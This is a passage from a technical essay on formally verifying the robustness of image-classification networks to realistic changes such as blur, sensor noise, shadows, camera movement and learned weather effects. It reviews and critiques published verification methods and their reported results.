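But the straight line models partial blur inaccurately. At half strength it gives an even mixture of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, which looks like a sharp picture with a faint ghost. A camera that shakes half as far produces a different picture. A sideways shake across nine pixels has nine weights of 1/9, and a shake across five pixels has five weights of 1/5. Half strength on the line to the nine-pixel kernel puts 5/9 in the centre and 1/18 in each of the other eight places, and no point on that line gives the five-pixel shake. For steady sideways or vertical movement, this is easily fixed by using a straight line from the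 sharp image to the three-pixel kernel, another from there to the five-pixel kernel, and so on up to nine. These lines contain every length in between exactly, if partly covered pixels count in proportion. This takes four queries instead of one, and each remains linear.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every kernel entry its own variable, which also covers angles between those that an engineer lists. It then adds independent noise of up to 0.04 to every pixel, because the camera of a vibrating car is subject to blur and noise together. The combination stays linear because each variable multiplies only constants. But if contrast changes after haze has been applied, the formula multiplies two variables together and the verifier has to approximate.

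Duong and colleagues ran 14,340 queries on networks of up to 3.8 million parameters. For horizontal motion blur, one leading verifier proved 169 of 300 properties and refuted 73 when the kernel followed a straight line. With free kernel entries and noise on every pixel, it proved 50 and refuted 206. They conclude that the narrower sets overstate how robust the networks are. This is partly right, but they don't state that the kernel entries must add up to 1. In their example for a five-pixel shake at any angle from 0 to 45 degrees, eleven entries each range from 0 to ⅕, so taken as written their sum can range from 0 to 2.2. Some of the new counterexamples may therefore be changes in brightness that no shake could cause. An engineer could prevent this by defining the centre entry as 1 minus the sum of the others, which keeps the layer linear.

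### Sensor noise

Of these conditions, only sensor noise gives a perturbation set with roughly the shape of a norm ball, because noise changes pixels independently. It is hard to choose the ball's radius.

Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, which free electrons in each pixel, and the number that arrive during an exposure varies at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the standard deviation is √N. A pixel that averages 10,000 electrons therefore fluctuates by about 100, or 1%, while one that averages 100 fluctuates by about 10, or 10%. The electronics add further noise. Because the noise depends on brightness, using one limit for all pixels is wrong even within a single picture, and bright areas need a wider interval than dark ones.

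Photon noise also has no upper limit, so no box contains all of it. Suppose an engineer allows each value to move by 4 standard deviations in either direction. For Gaussian noise, a single value falls outside that interval about once in 15,800. But the 200 × 66 colour image discussed earlier has 39,600 values, so on average 2.5 of them fall outside, and about 92% of images have at least one outside. A proof over this box would cover only about 8% of the camera's images. To contain 99.9% of them, the box needs to extend to about 5.6 standard deviations.

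This may be acceptable by day. If white corresponds to 10,000 electrons, 5.6 standard deviations at white are 0.056 on the scale from 0 to 1. At night a camera may amplify the signal so that 100 electrons already count as white. Then 5.6 standard deviations are 0.56, more than half the range from black to white, and a proof over such a box will almost certainly fail.

The box also contains extremely unlikely images. Suppose a neuron adds up all 39,600 values with weights of +1 or −1. Random errors mostly cancel, so the sum typically shifts by √39,600, or about 199 standard deviations of a single value. The worst image in the 4-standard-deviation box pushes every value to its limit in the most harmful direction, which shifts the sum by 158,400 standard deviations. Such a counterexample shows a real property of the network, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about sensor noise.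 This matters when reading *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), which found an aviation classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, because sets with thousands of free dimensions are harder to withstand than sets with one.

A probabilistic statement suits sensor noise better. Software can add simulated noise to the anchor image many times and run the network on each copy. If all of 6,905 copies give an acceptable output, then with 99.9% confidence the network fails on fewer than 0.1% of such images. At 30 pictures a second, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean one failure every 33 seconds on average. Showing a rate below one in ten million with the same confidence takes about 69 million copies without a failure, which is feasible for a small network and a few anchors.

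A box proof can also bound the probability of failure without sampling. With Gaussian noise, about one image in 13,000 falls outside a box of 6 standard deviations, so if the verifier proves the property over that box, noise causes failures at most that often. This bound depends heavily on the assumed distribution. At 100 electrons, photon noise exceeds its average by 5.6 standard deviations more than ten times as often as the Gaussian formula predicts. Camera software that smooths or resizes the image also mixes neighbouring pixels, so their errors are no longer independent.

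### Shadows, glare and other local light

Brightness and contrast formulas apply the same change to the whole image, but real light rarely changes everywhere at once. A bridge puts half the road in shadow, low sun bleaches one corner of the picture, and oncoming headlights bleach a small patch. Durand and colleagues list shadows among the changes that arise in the scene itself and that sets defined on pixels may fail to model.

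Bias fields partly address the objection. A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the picture. For example, the factor 1 + 0.3u, where u runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, models a scene lit from the right. More generally, the factor is a polynomial in the pixel's row and column, and a third-order polynomial has 16 coefficients. The positions are constants, so the picture is linear in the coefficients and one added layer is again enough. The idea comes from medical imaging, where it describes uneven magnetic fields in scanners. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) first used it for verification, on networks with up to 11 million parameters.

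Training strongly affects how many images can be certified. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, compared ordinary training with training that penalises failures anywhere in the bias-field set. Their figures are also dated. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters and the widest range they tried, the share of test images with a certificate rose from 0% to 62.9%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 82.9% to 76.6%. On a 17-million-parameter network that classifies brain tumours in scans, the certified share rose from 0% to 96.6%, and accuracy hardly changed. The training works well only if the bounds keep track of the shared coefficients. They proved that plain intervals give exactly the same bounds for a uniform brightness change as for the whole norm ball, which generalises the two-pixel example.

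Bias fields, however, have no sharp edges. Suppose the constant coefficient may vary by 40% and each of the others by a fifteenth as much, the proportions Henriksen and Lomuscio used. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the factor can then change by at most 2% from one pixel to the next. The edge of a bridge's shadow may halve the brightness within a pixel or two, so the set does not contain that shadow.

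A formula can describe a sharp edge, such as a shadow's, if the edge's position is known. Let m be 1 for pixels in the shadow, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along a soft edge. A pixel x becomes x(1 − a·m), which is linear in the shadow's depth a. Glare with a known outline works the same way, except that its pattern is added rather than multiplied.

In the industrial project *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of local model to a working detector that looks for new wildfires in infrared pictures from aircraft. The detector has 92,481 parameters and examines 25 × 25 pixel crops from two successive frames. In the first experiment, they planted a fire pattern in a real background, let its intensity rise to as much as double the starting value, and required that the detector's score never fall below its value at the start. All 2,011 queries finished within five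 minutes. The verifier proved 1,134 and found counterexamples for 877, or 44%. A counterexample does not necessarily mean a missed fire, since the score may dip and remain above the alarm threshold. But a test at only a few brightness values could overlook such a dip.

The second experiment dealt with the sensor's optics. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the lens spreads its energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The manufacturer supplied a function for this spread and confirmed it with laboratory measurements, which is better evidence of fidelity than most image models have. The function has four parameters: the fire's intensity, two for its position within the pixel, and one for manufacturing differences between lenses. This time the score had to stay above the alarm threshold throughout. The verifier proved 548 properties, refuted 212, and ran out of time on 1,251, even with four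 hours for each. These total 2,011 queries, but the experiment's description mentions 1,698.

The optical function is too complicated for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and verified it together with the vision network. On separate samples, the imitation's error was below the sensor's noise. Nobody has yet proved a bound on that error for all parameter values, so a proof strictly applies to the imitation rather than the optical function. The team lists proving such a bound as future work.

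The wildfire model succeeds because the manufacturer knows the shape of the local change and confines it to 25 pixels. The outline of a shadow on a road, by contrast, depends on the sun, the time of day and whatever stands beside the road. Headlights are harder to model, because the light they add to a pixel depends on the distance, angle and material of the surface it shows. Running a proof for every possible outline would take too long. Even if all shadows were upright rectangles, a 200 × 66 image would have about 44 million of them, and at one second per query the proofs would take 514 days for a single anchor. Mohapatra and colleagues tried every position for small square patches that cover part of an image, but they only ran the network on each picture, which takes far less computation than a proof, and their images were at most 32 × 32 pixels.

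Making the position of the edge a parameter reduces the number of queries to one, but the pixel values are then no longer linear in the parameters. As the edge sweeps across a pixel, that pixel jumps from its lit value to its shaded value. If the edge can move across 20 columns of a picture 66 rows high, simple bounds let 1,320 pixels vary independently between light and shade, so the set is again a norm ball in that region. To avoid this, the verifier has to split the movement into steps of less than a pixel. The same problem affects the whole picture when the camera turns or moves.

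## Writing camera pose as a geometric transformation

Formulas are still a strong option when the camera turns or moves, because the geometry that links a camera's position to its picture is exact, unlike the optics of rain or glare. The parameters are in degrees and centimetres, so a mechanic can measure how far the camera's bracket bends and an engineer can use that measurement to set the parameter range.

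### The value of a pixel as the picture turns

Software turns a picture by working backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it calculates which point of the original now lands there. That point usually lies between pixels, so the software averages the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones. This is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction b of the way from the upper row to the lower one, its value is

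(1 − a)(1 − b)p₁ + a(1 − b)p₂ + (1 − a)b·p₃ + ab·p₄,

where p₁ and p₂ are the upper pair of pixels and p₃ and p₄ the lower pair.

As the angle grows, the point travels along an arc. The pixel's value changes smoothly while the point stays within one square of four pixels. When the point crosses into the next square, two of the four pixels are replaced and the slope jumps, so a graph of the pixel's value against the angle is a curve with kinks. For a pixel 10 places from the centre, a 30-degree turn moves the point by 5.2 pixels and across about six of these borders. A single added layer, which was enough for uniform haze and blur, cannot represent such a curve.

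The simplest bound replaces the curve with its lowest and highest values. As with the moving shadow edge, this gives a set close to a norm ball. Mohapatra and colleagues instead wrote the rotation as a series of network layers. The verifier then bounds each sine, product and maximum in turn, losing some precision each time.

Interpolation also only approximates what a camera does, because a camera that turns samples the light again. Suppose a sharp edge runs through the middle of a pixel, so that three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0.5 and 1. If the camera turns by half a pixel, the edge may fall between two pixels, and the sensor records a step from 0 to 1. Interpolation gives 0.25 and 0.75 instead. The interpolated images are slightly too soft, and a set built from them doesn't contain the sharp one.

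### Enclosing the curve between straight lines

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole chain from angle to pixel value as a single function. Its system, DeepG, encloses the curve of each pixel's value against the angle between two straight lines. The paper illustrates this with one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit that turns by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians.

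DeepG first samples the curve. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. DeepG then finds the line that stays at or below all five samples with the smallest average gap. For an angle φ, that line is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The curve may still dip below the line between or beyond the samples, so the line is not yet a valid bound. At 45 degrees (0.785 radians), the line gives 0.36 but the pixel's value is about 0.30.

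DeepG next finds how far the line can rise above the curve. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steep a function can be. If the gap between curve and line is known at the middle of an interval and changes by at most L per radian, then within the interval it can fall below its midpoint value by at most L times half the interval's width. DeepG splits the range wherever this estimate is too rough and stops when it knows the line's largest rise above the curve to within a chosen tolerance. Here the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10. The lowered line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies below the curve at every angle in the range. DeepG finds the upper line the same way.

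Both lines contain φ, so the verifier can account for all pixels turning together, just as it could with the shared brightness variable b. The lines don't determine each pixel's exact value, so the verifier lets it vary independently between them. The gap between the lines acts like a small norm ball added to the true set of turned pictures, and a more precise method has to narrow that gap.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, bounded the curve with two lines on each side instead of one. The lower bound at any angle is the higher of the two lower lines, so it can follow a bend in the curve. On a small convolutional network that reads digits, the share of images they could certify for rotations up to 10 degrees rose from 20% to 48%. The share barely changed on a two-layer network, tested over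 smaller ranges where the curves are nearly straight. For combined rotation and shearing of CIFAR-10 photographs, DeepG's published result was 54.2%, while single lines with a stronger verifier certified 65.0% and double lines 66.0%, so nearly all the gain came from the verifier.

DeepG is also slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, timed it at 211 seconds per digit for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 photograph for up to 10 degrees either way. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise it could move closer to the curve. Their program therefore uses a formula to calculate the best line through each sample and keeps the best one, without a general-purpose solver.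 They also replaced the repeated splitting with a fixed grid, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. Their version took 0.40 seconds per digit and 7.58 seconds per photograph, and certified the same 98% and 65%. The speed-up of up to 526 times includes the gain from switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor.

Speed helped more than a better shape did. When Cohen and colleagues split the range of angles for digit images into 1-degree pieces instead of 6-degree pieces, the share of images certified rose from 86% to 98%. Batten and colleagues' method certifies 91% of the same images and took 28 seconds per image in its published tests.

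Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, split the range of transformations into extremely small pieces and used plain intervals on each. This is fast enough to run during training, so they trained networks to have narrow output bounds on such pieces. For digit networks trained this way, Cohen and colleagues found that the interval method certified 94% of images in 0.002 seconds each. On a CIFAR-10 network without this training, the share it certified stopped rising at 23%, even with the 20-degree range cut into ten million pieces, while the straight-line method certified 65%.

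Splitting the range into pieces works well for one parameter, but a camera has six: three angles and three directions of movement. Cutting each range into 30 pieces gives 729 million combinations. At the speed Cohen and colleagues achieved on digits, about 0.007 seconds per piece, one image would take 56 days.

The proofs also depend on a correct Lipschitz constant. If the constant is too small, the program lowers the line too little and the true curve may cross it. When Durand and colleagues rewrote the piecewise-linear algorithm, they added angles that the older version had left out of its search for the steepest slope. In April 2026 they also added a term that was missing from the code for the constant. A verifier cannot detect either error, because it only receives the finished lines.

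### Guarantees from random transformations

None of these methods certifies the large networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses sampling instead. It transforms the incoming picture many times by random amounts, runs the network on every copy and returns the label with the most votes. Rotating the picture slightly beforehand hardly changes the mix of copies, so the vote cannot flip suddenly.

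Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, state the guarantee as a formula. Suppose the random angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the leading label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has at most p_B. Then the vote is the same for every turn up to

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the vote holds up to 12.8 degrees. Nothing in the formula refers to the network's size.

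The formula assumes that two successive transformations equal one transformation by the total. This is true of brightness, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, but not of transformations that interpolate between pixels. If a row of pixels reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, shifting it by half a pixel and back again turns the bright pixel into 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the interpolation error by sampling angles and bounding how fast the error can change between them. The guarantee must hold despite an error of that size. They certified 30.4% of test images on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

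This guarantee covers the vote, not the network by itself. Yang and colleagues point out that a vote may take up to 10,000 network runs per image, or 300,000 a second for a camera taking 30 pictures a second. They also object that a random method may declare an unsafe set safe. That objection is weaker, because the engineer can choose how small the chance of this error is, and deterministic tools also make mistakes.

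Fischer and colleagues point out that in operation, the system receives a picture that has already been rotated. With a norm ball this does not matter, because if the received picture lies within ε of the original, the original lies within ε of the received picture, so a proof around the received picture covers the original. But rotating the received picture back does not restore the original. Certified percentages on a test set, such as DeepG's, therefore describe expected performance on similar images and do not certify the particular picture a camera delivers. Fischer and colleagues can certify individual pictures by calculating every original that could have produced the one received, but this takes a lot of computation.

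*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network as it is, without adding a vote, and bounds the probability that a randomly drawn transformation changes its label. For each of 6,000 randomly transformed copies, it records the largest change in any label's probability. If this change is less than half the gap between the two leading labels, the label cannot change. The method then uses the recorded values to bound the chance of a change that reaches half the gap. Because it uses how close each copy came to failing, it can support very low failure rates, but the proof assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the recorded values. Counting failures, as in the sensor-noise example, needs no such assumption, and 6,000 copies without a failure already limit the failure rate to about 0.1%.

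Both calculations concern the share of angles that cause a failure. If a network fails only between 2.00 and 2.01 degrees in a 10-degree range, that share is 0.1%, but a worst-case verifier would still refute the property. The low share is reassuring if a vibrating mount passes through all the angles, but not if a bent bracket holds the camera at 2.005 degrees.

### From a turned picture to a turned camera

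All the methods so far rotate, shift, stretch or slant a flat picture. Rotating the picture about its centre corresponds to camera roll, a rotation about the axis of the lens. Most other camera movements change the perspective. Durand and colleagues extended the approach to these movements for scenes in a single plane, such as a traffic sign or a road surface.

Two views of the same plane are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps positions in one picture to positions in the other:

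H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K holds the focal length in pixels and the position of the picture's centre. R is the rotation from the old camera position to the new one, and t is the translation. The vector n is perpendicular to the plane, and d is the plane's distance from the camera. Software writes a pixel's position as (u, v, 1), multiplies it by the matrix and divides the first two results by the third, which produces the perspective. To build the new picture, the software applies the inverse matrix to every new pixel and interpolates as before.

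If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the plane drops out of the formula, leaving H = KRK⁻¹. That version is exact for any scene, flat or not. For a yaw angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance x from the centre takes its value from the position

f · (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ),

where f is the focal length. With f = 500 pixels and a yaw of 2 degrees, the central pixel reads a point 17.5 pixels away. A pixel 200 to the right reads a point 20.5 pixels further right. If that pixel is also 100 rows below the centre, its source lies another 1.5 rows down. Yaw is therefore not a sideways shift, and a set of shifted pictures would misplace the edge of the frame by three pixels.

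The division can make the bounds fail because the denominator reaches zero at an angle that depends on the pixel (68 degrees for x = 200). The source point's speed grows without limit near that angle, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. In Durand and colleagues' datasets, these critical angles lie between 72 and 90 degrees, so a range of a few degrees avoids them. Durand and colleagues proved that the horizontal speed within such a range is greatest either at one end or at one other angle given by a formula. The program computes the speed at these angles to find the exact maximum.

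In the example, the source point of the pixel at x = 200 moves by about 10 pixels per degree, so at an edge between black and white the pixel can change completely within a tenth of a degree. For such a pixel, a fixed grid like that of Cohen and colleagues needs about 2,500 evaluations to keep the error to 0.01 over 5 degrees. Sharper pictures with longer focal lengths need more. Once the speed is known, the procedure is the same as that of Batten and colleagues, with two lines on each side and a correction for the largest violation.

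### What the low percentages measure

Durand and colleagues took 100 images from each of three benchmark datasets and verified one movement at a time, which gives 600 queries if each dataset had one network. The table shows the percentage of images certified for angles from 0 to 5 degrees and movements from 0 to 1 metre.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
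|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Results are best for roll and sideways movement, which under the study's assumptions reduce to rotating and slanting a flat picture. Developers often include these changes in training. The distances in metres need some caution, because a scanned digit has no camera position and the researchers chose focal lengths that gave similar changes across the datasets.

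The zeros for traffic signs have at least two causes. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the queries, so those results give no information about the network. Across all the queries on signs, it took an average of 89 minutes per image. A more detailed listing by movement shows no timeouts for signs, so it is unclear which movements the timeouts affected. In the remaining queries, about 70% of the total, the verifier finished without a proof.

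Even those do not prove that a real camera movement would fool the network. The verifier is complete only for the set it receives, which contains every combination of pixel values between the lines. A counterexample may therefore put one pixel on its upper line and its neighbour on its lower line, a combination that no angle produces. The network is still likely to be fragile to real movements, because it is small, its weights are coarsely rounded, and researchers had already found it brittle under ordinary norm balls. The zeros are good evidence about this benchmark network but not about traffic-sign recognition in general.

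Timeouts also make networks harder to compare. For yaw on CIFAR-10, the smallest network had 7 images certified and 1 timeout, while a wider one had 6 certified and 50 timeouts. Their certified percentages look similarly low, but the wider network's true score could be anywhere from 6% to 56%.

The team trained a network to detect whether a runway is visible in 32 × 32 images of landing approaches. It classified about 91% of the test images correctly, but the team could certify only 16% of the tested images under movements of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1 degree.

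If the aircraft is 100 metres above the runway with its camera level, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the source point of any pixel by at most 0.016 pixels, so no pixel's value can change by more than 0.016, and most change far less. In the benchmark tests the team set the tolerance of the Lipschitz search to 0.01, so each line may lie up to 0.01 further from the curve than necessary. If they used the same setting for the runway, the tolerance was about as large as the effect of the movement, and the verifier had to treat this tolerance as independent noise on every pixel. The two small networks that Paterson and colleagues compared withstood norm balls of only 0.002 on one image. The 16% may therefore reflect the tolerance more than the network's response to movement.

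The result for rotation is more worrying. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a yaw of 1 degree shifts a 32-pixel-wide image by half a pixel, which can change a pixel on a sharp edge by half the full range. Even training with random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random changes of perspective did not produce a network that the method could certify.

Ordinary testing could distinguish weak networks from loose bounds with little effort. An engineer can run the network at several thousand angles within the range, and any failure is a real counterexample. If the network passes at every angle tested, loose bounds are the more likely reason the proof failed, and a smaller tolerance or finer pieces may complete it. Durand and colleagues do not report such a test.

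### Pixels from outside the frame

A camera that turns right captures parts of the scene that were beyond the right edge of the anchor image, and no geometric formula can supply them. For an image 640 pixels wide and a focal length of 500 pixels, the last 24 columns of the new image have no source in the anchor image at 2 degrees of yaw. At 5 degrees, 58 columns have none, or 9% of the width.

Software fills the gap by padding, and most verification studies pad with black, as Yang and colleagues do by default. A proof over such a set covers pictures with a black bar down one side, which no working camera records. Durand and colleagues compared five ways of padding on CIFAR-10. With yaw up to 2.5 degrees, they certified 34% of images with black padding, 33% with grey, 35% with wrapping from the opposite side, and 42% with either repeated border pixels or mirroring. With yaw up to 5 degrees,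 all five rates were between 7% and 9%. Mirrored padding did not help the traffic-sign network, so black borders do not explain its zeros.

Mirrored padding looks natural, but its content is made up. Where the real scene has a pedestrian just outside the frame, the perturbation set contains a reflection of the pavement. This is a serious problem for a driving network that must react to people entering from the side, though it matters little for a sign in the middle of the picture. If the camera records a wider picture than the network uses, the engineer can avoid padding by turning the full picture before cropping it. The missing columns then come from real data, up to the angle at which the crop reaches the edge of the recording.

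### Scenes with depth

A homography that includes a translation is exact for only one plane. With a focal length of 500 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm to the side shifts an object 5 metres away by 10 pixels and an object 50 metres away by 1 pixel. This difference is called parallax. A homography can still model a flat road exactly, even though the road stretches from near to far, because the formula assigns each row the right distance. But it cannot correctly move both a signpost at 5 metres and a building behind it at 50 metres. If the formula uses the plane of the signpost, it moves the building 9 pixels too far. The real camera movement also uncovers a strip of building that the post had hidden, and the anchor image contains no pixels for that strip.

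Formulas therefore work well for some conditions and poorly for others. A camera knocked out of alignment mostly rotates, and rotation about the lens causes no parallax. In practice the camera turns about its bracket, so the lens also moves slightly. If the bracket is 5 cm from the lens, a 5-degree turn moves the lens by 4.4 mm, which shifts an object 5 metres away by less than half a pixel. The set remains accurate unless something is very close. Formulas work poorly when the car drives half a metre nearer the kerb in a busy street, because every parked car, post and pedestrian then shifts by its own amount in the image.

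One option is to record the depth. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues certify networks against camera movement with pixel-wise smoothing, a method that gives statistical guarantees and that Durand and colleagues contrast with their own. Pixel-wise smoothing needs a point cloud of the scene, which is a list of 3D positions such as a laser scanner produces. A program can then project each point into the moved camera according to its distance, so near and far objects shift by different amounts. The method requires a scan for every anchor image, which ordinary photo datasets don't include, and a scan from a single position has the same gaps behind objects as the picture.

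Another reply is to divide the picture into layers. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own transformation and a mask, which is 1 where the object covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. With one object, a pixel becomes

(1 − α) · background + α · object,

where α is the value of the moved mask at that pixel. With several objects, the program applies this rule from back to front. DeepG supplies straight-line bounds for every object and every mask. The formula multiplies these bounded quantities together, so a general method for linear bounds has to enclose the products, which adds some looseness.

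Estornell and colleagues applied this to three standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and swinging a two-part arm whose lower half moves with the upper one. The networks received only images, of up to 100 × 100 pixels in colour. For a range of starting positions, the method bounds the possible images, then the network's commands, then the positions that can follow, and repeats this for the next step. The bounds remained useful for several steps but widened with time, most of all for the lower half of the arm. Bounding one set of 100 × 100 images took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm.

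In principle, the same layers could handle parallax by using one homography for the signpost and another for the building. Nobody has shown this on road scenes. The simulated exercises are easier because their pictures contain a few simple shapes on a background that the program already knows in full. For a photograph of a street, somebody would have to cut out every object, measure its distance and supply the picture of whatever it hides, all of which a simulator already stores.

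## Learning the set from images of the condition

Some conditions have no usable formula. Snow covers lane markings, settles on signs and melts first where tyres have passed. On a wet road at night, headlights and shop windows reflect as streaks on the tarmac. An engineer would need to know the shape, material and temperature of every surface in such a scene to write an equation for how it looks. But photographs of these conditions are easy to take, and each one already combines all the effects correctly. The case for learned sets is that a network can extract the change from photographs and still define the set exactly in mathematical terms, as a verifier requires.

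### From pairs of images to a ball of codes

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks, on pairs of images. Each pair contains an anchor and a changed version of the same scene.

1. The encoder receives both images and compresses the change into a latent code, a list of numbers (about 500 for small photographs). It outputs a mean and a spread for each number.
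2. The decoder receives the anchor and a code drawn from that distribution, and has to rebuild the changed image.
3. The prior network receives only the anchor and predicts where its codes should lie. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt image and any gap between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's.
4. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. For a new anchor, the prior network supplies a centre and a scale, and the perturbation set consists of the decoder's outputs for every code within a radius ε of that centre.

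The set is {g(z, x₀) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}, where g is the decoder and z is the code, measured from the centre in the prior network's standard deviations. It has the same form as a set built from a formula, with z in place of yaw or fog density. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and take the largest distance from the centre.

The method needs paired images of each scene, but not many versions of it. On handwritten digits that software had rotated, rescaled and shifted, training with one changed copy of each digit worked as well as training with an unlimited number of copies. But photos of the same street in July and under snow differ in their parked cars, pedestrians and leaves as well as in the snow.

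*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) uses unpaired images for weather. Its system, GCERT, takes one collection of sunny pictures and another of rainy ones, which may show different places. One generator turns sunny pictures into rainy ones, a second turns them back, and training requires the round trip to restore the original. This discourages the generators from altering the road, but without a real rainy picture of the same scene, nobody can measure how accurate the generated one is.

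### Two conditions for a valid set

Wong and Kolter state two conditions that a learned set should meet for a pair of images, an original and its changed version. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain an image within a distance δ of the real changed image. The sufficient likelihood property requires the real changed image to have at least a stated probability under the distribution of images produced by random codes. Proofs depend on the first property because they do not cover a real image that is far from every image in the set. The second is useful for training on random samples.

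They prove that a low enough training loss implies both conditions, and that δ shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its theoretical minimum. They also warn that real autoencoders may never reach that minimum. The theorem applies to pairs on which the loss is low, so it gives no guarantee for photographs from a new town.

In their first large experiment, the changes were 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest severity, including snow, frost, fog and several blurs. The mean approximation error on test images, which measures the first condition, was 0.005. This is the average squared difference per pixel value, so the typical difference is its square root, about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some images could have much larger errors, since the mean would also be 0.005 if one picture in twenty had an error of 0.1 and the rest had none.

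The snow in this experiment is also artificial. Software adds it to clean photographs, so the autoencoder learned to imitate a program that already existed. The second experiment is better evidence for the approach because it used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lightings. The mean error in that experiment was 0.006.

Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers on the worst images they could find in the learned set, and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when a program searches the learned set for a failure. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, with a radius of 3.9, robust accuracy was 66.1%. In the text, they compare this with 17.8% for augmentation, which is training directly on the corrupted images, but their table lists 37.2% for augmentation and 17.8% for ordinary training. Training on random samples from the learned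 set reached 63.3%, so most of the gain came from having the set rather than from searching it for the worst case.

On the lighting photographs, the task was to label the material of each pixel, such as fabric or paper. Training on the learned set gave 35.4% robust accuracy at the full radius of 17, against 27.1% for training on the photographs directly. When tested on the photographs, direct training did better, with 45.2% against 41.7%. The robust accuracy comparison favours the learned set, because the same set supplied both the training images and the test.

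These figures come from searches, which can miss failures. To get guarantees, Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing, as in the work on rotated pictures, but added the noise to the code instead of the angle. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they certified 39.4% of images at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. The full set has a radius of 28.

The certified part of the set contains few weather corruptions. Each type of corruption lies in its own range of distances from the centre, and a ball of radius 5 contains all the motion blur and defocus blur but leaves out the snow, frost and fog. The certificates at radius 3.9 therefore mainly cover changes such as blur, for which engineers already have formulas.

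### Joining the generator to the network

An engineer can place the generator in front of the network under test, as with the layers added for brightness, so that the verifier works on codes instead of pixels.

In the two-pixel example, suppose a generator has learned from photographs that a condition changes the pixels to 0.6 + 0.05z and 0.4 + 0.1z, for z between −1 and 1. The network subtracts the second pixel from the first, so the generator and network together compute 0.2 − 0.05z. The verifier has to consider only one variable, z, and the lowest output is 0.15, above the required 0.1.

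*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this to an aircraft that taxis using a camera on its wing. The network receives an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed rule then calculates the steering angle from these estimates. The generator has four inputs: the true distance in metres, the true heading error in degrees, and two latent variables for anything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The verifier therefore handles these four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

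Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, bounded the steering command in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway.

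Yuan and colleagues reduce the number of variables to one by representing each change as a direction in the space of codes. The set is then a straight segment from the original picture's code to the code for the strongest change. A ReLU layer turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments, so a verifier can calculate the output exactly. For handwritten-digit classifiers with up to six layers, a complete proof took less than four seconds per image.

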